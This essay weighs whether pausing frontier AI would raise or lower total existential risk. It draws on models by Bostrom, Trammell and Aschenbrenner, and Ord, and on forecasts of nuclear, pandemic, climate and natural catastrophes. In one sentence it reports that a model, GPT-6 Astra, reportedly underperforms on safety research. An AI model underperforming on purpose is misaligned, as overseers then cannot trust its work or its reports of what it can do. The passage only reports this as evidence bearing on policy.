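Even a modest concern for future people would change the result considerably, because in this model the best date is only slightly better than much later ones. Suppose again that the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If the world waited ten years instead of eight months, the average person's remaining life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,020, a loss of 9 percent, while the risk would fall from 19 percent to 7 percent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive should prefer to wait.

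The 1,400-year figure is also an assumption. Bostrom calls it conservative because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. Critics doubt that everyone would receive the treatments. Some fear that whoever controlled the AI would keep other people in lasting servitude, an outcome worse than death that the model does not include. If success added only 20 years to everyone's life, the best delay in the same example would be nearly 11 years.

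Medicine might also advance without superintelligence, perhaps with help from existing AI. Bostrom agrees that this would strengthen the case for waiting. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. In his scenario with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to their post-launch level as soon as AGI arrives.

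Critics complain that Bostrom treats a medical breakthrough without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates its probability. He considers one more plausible if AGI is decades away, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence's treatments would probably need some of that time too, but in his model death rates fall on the day it is launched.

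### Whose interests count

Bostrom also made one of the best-known arguments for patience. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he considered everyone who might ever live and showed that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that time, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A delay of a few decades would hardly matter. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies Bostrom's paper as the intellectual foundation for giving extinction risk from AI an extraordinary moral weight that ordinary policy questions lack.

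Matthew Barnett, who is sceptical of delaying AI, argues that this reasoning does not support delay as directly as people suppose. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that did so could carry on a civilisation of their own, and their lives might have value too. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, has no automatic reason to prefer a future run by humans. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

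He agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But if their deaths are the reason to fear AI, their interest in new medicine counts too. He thinks this favours speeding up if the risk of extinction is fairly low, for example below 15 percent, and delaying if it is very high.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still argue for delay, for example by showing that AI would not be conscious or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering, but he says that advocates of delay rarely make that case. His critics reply that he has given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse, so people should suspend judgement. But replacing humanity would be irreversible, which is a reason to find out what AI minds are worth before taking the risk. Even if finding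 out took decades, the delay would lose very little of the future's total value, which matters to someone who counts the whole future.

An earlier model shows how much the best launch date depends on whose interests count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting, but the danger of waiting is the risk of other existential catastrophes, such as a war with biological or nuclear weapons, instead of the ordinary deaths of individuals. If only the survival of civilisation counts, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h / (h + r), where h is the yearly chance of such a catastrophe and r is the yearly rate at which the AI risk falls. If h were 0.1 percent (an invented figure), a world with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year should wait 29 years, until the risk is below 1 percent.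 In Bostrom's basic model, the same world should wait 8 months. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast research makes it safer, and still disagree by decades about when to launch. For someone who counts only the survival of civilisation, the case for hurrying depends on how large h is.

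## The case that standing still is dangerous

If the yearly chance of some other catastrophe never falls, a civilisation that waits long enough will suffer one. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill applies this reasoning to technology as a whole. If the world had stopped at the technology of the 1920s, it would eventually have run out of fossil fuels with nothing to replace them. If it stopped today, people could still start a nuclear war or release an engineered virus, and they might never develop the means to prevent either.

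MacAskill worries that progress could stall even if nobody tries to slow it. According to *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, he worries because discoveries are getting harder to make and birth rates fall as countries grow richer. By one estimate from economists, doubling the level of technology takes four times as much research effort as the previous doubling did. If a fixed number of researchers needed ten years for one doubling, they would need 40 for the next and 160 for the one after. The number of researchers can't keep growing forever once the population stops growing. AI that does research could keep progress going, in which case halting AI would also remove a remedy for stagnation elsewhere.

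The stagnation MacAskill describes would affect every technology and have no planned end, whereas most people who want to slow AI have in mind a delay of months or years in one field. His argument is therefore strongest against a permanent halt. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, questions the related assumption that society would stay the same if its technology did. The post still accepts that stopping could turn out to be the safer choice, because both options carry risks that have to be compared.

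### Less time at each dangerous level

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, have built a mathematical model to make that comparison. Aschenbrenner posted a first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, in 2019. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, written for a general audience, he concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes more cautiously that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

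The December 2024 version of the paper sets out the model in stages. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which they call A. The catastrophes they count are human extinction and anything equally complete and permanent. To get the cumulative hazard, they multiply the hazard rate at each level by the time the world spends there, and add up the results:

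cumulative hazard = ∫ (hazard rate at level A ÷ speed of progress at level A) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, which halves the hazard from crossing that level. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives the example of ten dangerous steps that the world could take in 5 years or in 20. If the hazard rate were 1 percent a year throughout, the cumulative hazard would be 0.05 on the fast path and 0.20 on the slow one.

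In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous and still reduce total risk, because the world both reaches and leaves the dangerous levels of technology sooner. This only helps if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, which cannot happen if technology stops advancing for good, even at a fairly safe level. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions they would presumably fail to survive one.

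### Paying for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate could eventually fall because richer people will pay more for safety. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to someone who already has a lot, while a longer future becomes more valuable as life improves. Economists use similar reasoning to explain why pollution may rise and then fall as a country develops, which they call an environmental Kuznets curve. The same pattern in the hazard rate would be an existential risk Kuznets curve.

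In this part of the model, people consume a share x of what their technology could provide and give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology therefore doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that did both would consume as much as before and face half the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α because otherwise safety measures could keep up with technology only if consumption fell towards zero.

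They also need the value of extra consumption to decline quickly enough. In the simulation, each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 65 percent, in line with central estimates in macroeconomics. If each doubling cut it by half or less, catastrophe would eventually be certain even under the best policy.

In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today. It rises to almost 0.2 percent over the next 25 years, until people start to pay for safety, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that put all technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

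On these figures, freezing all technology for ten years at today's hazard rate would add 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. A permanent freeze would take about 430 years to accumulate as much hazard as the growing world ever faces. In this simulation, the danger of standing still builds up slowly, so it is a much stronger objection to a halt of centuries than to one of a few years.

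The argument about wealth depends on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who balances consumption against safety for the whole of society. The planner can be quite impatient, but their model has no companies or countries that could gain by leaving safety to others. The argument also requires people to keep control of AI, because a society that has lost control can't buy safety however rich it is. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the result applies to an economy "with humans still in charge", and a lack of coordination could prevent it.

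Actual spending on safety does not match the planner's. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that in most of its scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce risk from AI would be justified, even if future generations counted for nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk of every kind, roughly a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of world output. They think this greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work with several purposes. But the estimate would have to be thousands of times too low for actual spending to reach Jones's figure.

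The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection, according to a forum *Summary* of his work. He complained that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version ties existential risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands this criticism, and technology does raise the hazard rate directly in that model. But the argument still depends on whether giving up consumption makes dangerous technology safer. This seems plausible for pandemics, where money buys vaccines and detection, but money may achieve much less for a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align.

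### When haste adds danger

Transition risk responds to speed differently from the state risk discussed so far. Suppose developing a technology takes ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through all ten safely is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, whether they take one year or ten. Going twice as fast doubles the hazard per year but halves the number of years. An earlier model by Jones, which he compared to Russian roulette, works this way.

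Running ten experiments at once may be more dangerous than running them in sequence, however, because nobody can apply the lessons of one to the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly hazard proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). Since the time taken is proportional to 1/speed, the total transition risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Speed therefore makes no difference if ζ is 1, but going twice as fast doubles the total risk if ζ is 2. Amodei's fear that capability will outrun understanding, and Hammond's that AI will close the gaps between models, are reasons to think that ζ is above 1 for AI.

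The following toy calculation, with invented numbers, puts the two kinds of risk together. Let g be the speed of progress relative to today, and suppose that crossing some dangerous range of technology carries a cumulative hazard of

0.2/g + 0.05g.

The first term is state risk, which shrinks as speed increases, and the second is transition risk, with ζ equal to 2. Each of the last two columns of the table changes one assumption.

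| Speed (g) | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Total if transition risk is always 0.05 | Total if 0.2 and 0.05 change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

In the main case, the safest speed is twice today's, since √(0.2/0.05) = 2. Moving at four times today's speed is exactly as dangerous as staying at today's speed. If transition risk did not depend on speed, faster would always be safer. If the 0.2 and 0.05 were swapped, so that most of today's danger came from the transition, the safest speed would be half of today's.

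The business blog 2PM quotes the December 2025 paper as saying that the safest growth rate "remains positive" as long as there is any state risk. The toy formula has the same property, since the first term grows without limit as g approaches zero. A positive rate can still be far below the present one, but 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) treats the paper as a case against slowing down and says that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. In the toy formula, a different guess about which kind of risk is larger is enough to make slower progress safer.

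The formula also assumes that the world will eventually cross the whole range. A permanent stop would avoid the remaining transition risk, and if it began early enough, it could be the safer choice for a long time, as in the comparison with 430 years of frozen technology.

Good policy can make speed safer here too. In the 2024 model, faster development makes the planner spend more on protection, and some protection works for many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, covers every laboratory in a city. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk for any ζ below 5 once the planner has started paying for safety, but only for ζ below 1 before then. The simulated planner starts paying about 25 years from now, so the limit of 1 applies today. The authors add that their formula overstates the benefit of shared protection, because some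 safety equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

### Technology in general and AI alone

After explaining the model, *AI acceleration* concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is narrower than that. It applies when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together, including vaccines, methods of detection and knowledge of how to avoid wars. They say that speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything.

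They also give an example in which speeding up dangerous technology but not safety measures is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that after t years they have divided the hazard rate by (1 + t)². If dangerous technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the yearly hazard falls so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. AI would fit this example if developers sped up while laws, tests and public understanding did not.

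Whether they do depends partly on how much AI helps with safety. An AI that speeds up protective research as much as everything else is closer to the balanced case. GPT-6 Astra reportedly underperforms on safety research, which is some evidence against that balance for now, though a later model could do better.

A pause in frontier AI would leave most other research running. Scientists could still use existing AI to develop vaccines and study how to prevent wars. The pause would increase other dangers only to the extent that stronger AI would have reduced them sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, even a one-year freeze of all technology adds 0.001 to the cumulative hazard. On that figure, a year's pause would improve the odds of survival if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If the hazard from other sources were ten times higher, the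 pause would have to lower AI risk by about one point. Gan's model gives a reduction of 60 percentage points for an early pause, but it starts from a 75 percent risk and assumes that safety research works.

This comparison becomes less favourable to a pause if AI takes over most scientific research. Slowing AI would then slow nearly all technology, including protective technology, and the general model would apply more closely. The same AI would also speed up the invention of weapons, so its effect on the balance between protection and danger would matter more.

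In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one reader doubts that the argument still works if advanced AI makes the hazard rate rise to a very high peak. If the danger is pure state risk and the world has to cross the peak anyway, its height doesn't matter, because spending less time there is always safer. The reader's stronger objection is that people might flatten the peak by spending more on safety while the economy grows at the same rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this, since they support targeted measures that do little to slow broader progress. An AI pause is certainly targeted, but how much it would slow broader progress depends on how much of that progress comes from frontier AI.

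### If progress also brings the end nearer

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord questions a different part of the case for speed. Suppose a burst of progress put every part of civilisation permanently a year ahead. Economists would usually count this as a lasting gain, because life at each later date would be better. Ord points out that this reasoning leaves out how humanity's history ends.

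Ord measures the value of the future by adding up the quality of life over time, a method he develops in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, being a year ahead means skipping a year at today's quality and gaining one at the final quality. But if humanity will end because it invents something fatal, being a year ahead also means inventing it a year sooner, so the world skips a year at today's quality and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

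Suppose, using invented numbers, that the quality of life is 1 today, soon rises to 10, and stays there for about 1,000 years. Being a year ahead is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 if the end date is fixed, and −1 if progress itself determines when the end comes. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected gain is 4. But the whole future is worth about 10,000, so if the burst of progress raised the chance of losing nearly all of it by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be about 10, which exceeds even the gain of 9 with a fixed end date.

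In the Russian roulette case, where transition risk does not depend on speed, going faster leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged but makes any catastrophe come sooner. Someone who cares about how long humanity lasts as well as whether it survives would count that as a loss. That loss could still be worth accepting if the expected benefits of success were large enough, as they are in the example above.

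Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad or try to say which kind of ending is more likely, and his argument allows that progress could be much better than permanent stagnation. He notes that progress might lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but thinks this would be hard to show because natural extinction risk is so small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year. Any strong case that standing still is dangerous therefore has to rest on dangers people have created.

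### Evidence that would fix the shape of the curve

To find the safest speed, researchers would need to know how large the state risk is and how much of it would remain during a halt. If all research stopped, nuclear weapons would still exist, but nobody would be inventing new ways to make a virus more dangerous. Assuming that the hazard rate would stay the same during a halt may therefore exaggerate the danger of stopping.

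The value of ζ is harder to estimate, but incident records could help. Suppose AI developers halved the time between model generations. If the number of serious incidents per generation stayed the same, that would suggest a ζ of about 1, and if it doubled, a ζ of about 2. But later models are also more capable, so an increase might come from their capability rather than the pace. Comparing developers that reached similar capabilities at different speeds would help separate the two. Even then, smaller incidents might be a poor guide to catastrophes, which nobody can observe repeatedly.

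Researchers could also check whether people spend more on safety as danger and wealth increase. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that economic models in which they do seem consistent with the data on societies in general. More relevant evidence for AI would be the share of compute developers give to safety, how strictly they apply their own rules when a rival is close, and how quickly governments respond to incidents. If these measures did not improve as AI became more dangerous, there would be little reason to expect growth alone to lower the hazard rate.

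Finally, someone would have to find out how much protective work depends on the newest models. If vaccine developers and security teams can do most of their work with existing AI, a pause on stronger systems would delay little of it. If they continue to need each new generation of models, a pause would prolong other dangers, and the resulting harm would depend on how likely those dangers are.

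## Which other catastrophic risks a slowdown would leave running

Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are among the dangers that would continue during a slowdown in frontier AI. Estimates of a single danger can differ more than a hundredfold, partly because they refer to different outcomes.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers who study global catastrophes gave a 30 percent chance that nuclear wars would kill a million people by 2100, a 10 percent chance that they would kill a billion, and a 1 percent chance that they would cause human extinction. Any of these figures could be cited as "the risk of nuclear war". Civilisational collapse, in which survivors lose the institutions and industry that modern life depends on, lies between mass death and extinction, and surveys rarely ask about it separately.

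The best-known list of estimates is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia) within 100 years. He wrote that his figures show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can be even that certain.

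In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They gave separate estimates for the chance of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: over 10% die, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
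|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| All risks, including AI | 17% | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The experts' median probability for a nuclear catastrophe was 8 percent, twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction from one was seven times as high as the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median implies that a nuclear catastrophe would have about a 2 percent chance of ending in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and about 7 percent by the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about the climate after a nuclear war than about the chance of the war.

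Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, changed few minds. The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. Wording also matters, since members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

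The two groups scored almost the same on the first 38 questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so we can't use accuracy to decide which group to believe. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

More recently, in March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, which leaves about 2 for everything else.

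### Nuclear war

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the largest survey of nuclear experts, Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

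No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these estimates are judgements that depend on what people compare the future to. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters started from a rate of zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or tried to estimate how close each Cold War false alarm came to war. One team noted that these choices could change the answer tenfold. Earlier experts were gloomier: in a 2005 survey, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, which was the more likely outcome even at 20 percent.

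A nuclear war could probably cause human extinction only through a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that climate modellers disagree about how bad this would be. One team estimates over 5 billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even the first estimate leaves billions of survivors, and a war between the great powers would probably strike the Northern Hemisphere hardest. Such a war could still destroy civilisation in the countries that fought it, and nobody knows whether civilisation would survive elsewhere.

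The danger appears to be growing. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, Ord points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the MacArthur Foundation's decision to stop funding nuclear peace work, after providing about 45 percent of the field's funding. He also expected arsenals to grow once New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired. It did so in February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension. The nuclear survey was done before then, but the experts knew the expiry date, so their 5 percent may already allow for it.

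Advanced AI might reduce the danger by catching false alarms or helping inspectors verify a new treaty. But the measures experts favour don't depend on new technology. Williams and colleagues described six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states and reviews of how each state might launch by accident. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk, but gave the network and the reviews each only a 15 percent chance of adoption. Even if an AI designed a better network, governments would still have to agree to use it.

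AI could also make nuclear war more likely by giving leaders less time to decide, or by helping one side find the other's weapons. Submarines matter to the second risk because they let a country hide some of its missiles at sea and strike back after an attack. But the median participant in the survey said that easier detection of submarines would not change their forecast, so this risk may be smaller than it seems.

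### Natural and engineered pandemics

Forecasters have more historical evidence on natural pandemics. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Bridget Williams reports that most teams in the 2022 tournament estimated that pandemics killing over 1 percent of humanity within five years have historically occurred at a rate of about 0.3 percent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another by 2100 would be over 20 percent. Most forecasters gave a lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that a natural pandemic would kill over 10 percent of people by 2100.

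To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how one could do this by itself, and Ord put the chance at 1 in 10,000 over a century.

Engineered pandemics are the most disputed of the non-AI risks. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about three times that of the tournament's experts and more than 200 times that of its superforecasters. However, the experts' figure comes from only seven people, and both tournament figures include natural diseases. People who fear engineered pathogens point out that biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and that some groups would use it to make weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s, also tried to make anthrax weapons. Sceptics reply that a contagious weapon is hard to aim and may infect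 its makers, so most states and terrorists would choose something else.

A disease could also bring down civilisation without infecting everyone. In one scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe, a fast outbreak keeps so many workers at home that food, water and power supplies fail. In another, a pathogen with a long incubation period spreads to most of humanity before anyone notices it.

In the tournament, the experts gave much higher totals than the superforecasters for deaths from pathogens, but the two groups gave similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of the risk they counted as biological comes from AI, and a pause in frontier AI might reduce it.

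Protection against pandemics has improved in some ways since 2020. Companies made several Covid vaccines within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two years. Researchers can now read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new disease before anyone knows to look for it. But Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent on defence against the next pandemic, and scientists continue to make existing pathogens more dangerous to study them.

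In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to stop them, as would natural predators. The danger exists only if someone creates these organisms, so abandoning the research would remove it. A pause in frontier AI would not remove it, though it might leave anyone trying to make them with less help.

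AI could change the risk of pandemics more than it changes any other risk on this list, for better or worse. Before DeepMind's AlphaFold, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins; DeepMind has since published predictions for 200 million. Similar tools could speed up vaccine development, but they could also help someone design a pathogen. Ord thinks chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could build a biological weapon. Very few people want to kill millions, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. Researchers can test how much help current models actually give by running experiments on them.

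### Extreme climate change

In 2020, Ord put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over a century, the same as for nuclear war. His estimate was a judgement about the worst cases, and two of the things it depended on have since improved. Emissions are heading for a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios that climate scientists used, well below the worst one. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Ord had worried most about warming above the likely range. The older science implied about a 1 in 6 chance that a doubling would cause more than 4.5 °C of warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers it 95 percent likely that the figure is below 5 °C.

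Although climate change carries a lower extinction risk, droughts, heat and failed harvests could kill very large numbers of people without ending civilisation. Nobody has ruled out more extreme outcomes either. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels (about 1,300 parts per million) break up the low clouds that cool the planet, which adds another 8 °C. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite researchers who call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

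Better AI might help design cheaper batteries, solar panels or ways to remove carbon from the air. Progress on some of these has been slower than expected. In 2022 the median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. New designs would be valuable, but people would still have to build and pay for them on an enormous scale. AI also uses a lot of electricity, and a data centre boom could raise emissions if fossil fuels supplied the power. A two-year delay in frontier AI would matter little for the climate unless the delayed systems would soon have transformed energy.

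### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Researchers can use all of human prehistory as evidence about the risk of extinction from natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Early humans of the genus *Homo* go back about 2 million years, and applying the same one-in-ten standard to that period gives the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

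This calculation could be biased because only a species that survived can do it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors of very dangerous conditions would usually look back on a shorter history than ours. If natural disasters usually wiped out a species like ours within about 1,000 years, the few that developed science would mostly have done so quickly. In their main model, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if developing science always takes a fixed and very long time, which they find implausible.

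The limits apply only to extinction from dangers that early humans also faced, not to nuclear war or engineered diseases. They also don't rule out mass death without extinction, and modern cities depend on supply chains that hunter-gatherers did not need. Geologists estimate that eruptions as large as that of Toba, 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. If they happen every 60,000 years, the chance of one this century is about 0.17 percent. Volcanologists doubt that such an eruption would cause human extinction, but it could ruin harvests around the world.

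Asteroids are the one danger that patient work has clearly reduced. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord put the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. Advanced AI might help astronomers find the rest and help people grow food under a darkened sky. The ability to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also let someone steer one towards it. Using the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, two more years without advanced AI would expose humanity to at most about a 0.0002 percent chance of natural extinction.

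### War between great powers

A war between great powers could kill tens of millions of people with conventional weapons alone, and it would make several other catastrophes more likely. In 2020 Ord called such a war "almost unthinkable" within the decade, but four years later he wrote that the war in Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war.

The median expert in the 2024 nuclear survey put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, from 5 to 10 percent. Together, these answers imply that half of the 5 percent risk (0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points) comes from futures where China invades. Medians from separate questions don't always fit together this neatly, but the answers suggest that relations between a few governments matter more than any new device. Experts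 thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but put its probability at only 5 percent.

War also weakens protection against other catastrophic risks. Countries at war are less likely to share samples of a new virus or cut emissions together, and a country ruined by war can't divert an asteroid. Adding up the risks separately therefore underestimates the total.

AI might lower the chance of war by helping governments understand one another's intentions, or by making attacks easier to detect and repel. It might also raise that chance by giving one side a sudden military advantage, or by making its rivals fear that it will soon have one. Competition over AI could itself start a war, so the effect of a slowdown depends on whether the great powers accept it together.

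### A break-even test

The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose that all other existential risks come to 0.1 percent a year and that advanced AI would remove half of them. A two-year delay then costs 0.001 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that AI carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that developers use the delay to cut this by a tenth. The gain is 1 percentage point, ten times the cost. In general, a delay reduces total risk if

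AI risk × proportional cut > yearly risk from other causes × share AI would remove × years of delay.

Each row below changes only the inputs it names, and the results are in percentage points.

| Change to the example | Cost of delay | Gain from safer AI | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AI risk is 5% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AI risk is 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| The delay cuts AI risk by a hundredth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
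| Other risks come to 1% a year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The delay lasts 20 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AI risk is 5%, AI would remove all other risk, and the delay lasts 10 years | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| AI would increase other risks by half | −0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The 5 percent figure is the median answer of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their mean answer was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

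The comparison is fairer when the estimates of AI risk and other risks come from the same people, because pairing one person's high estimate of other risks with another's low estimate of AI risk makes it easy to get the answer one wants. In the 2022 tournament, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pathogens and nuclear weapons. The next table uses both estimates from the same people and assumes a two-year delay and an AI that would remove half of the other risk. It shows the smallest cut in AI risk that would make up for the delay.

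| Whose estimates | Outcome | Other risks, per year | AI risk | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 0.067% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 0.027% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.001% | 0.38% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% die | 0.075% | 2.1% | 3.5% |

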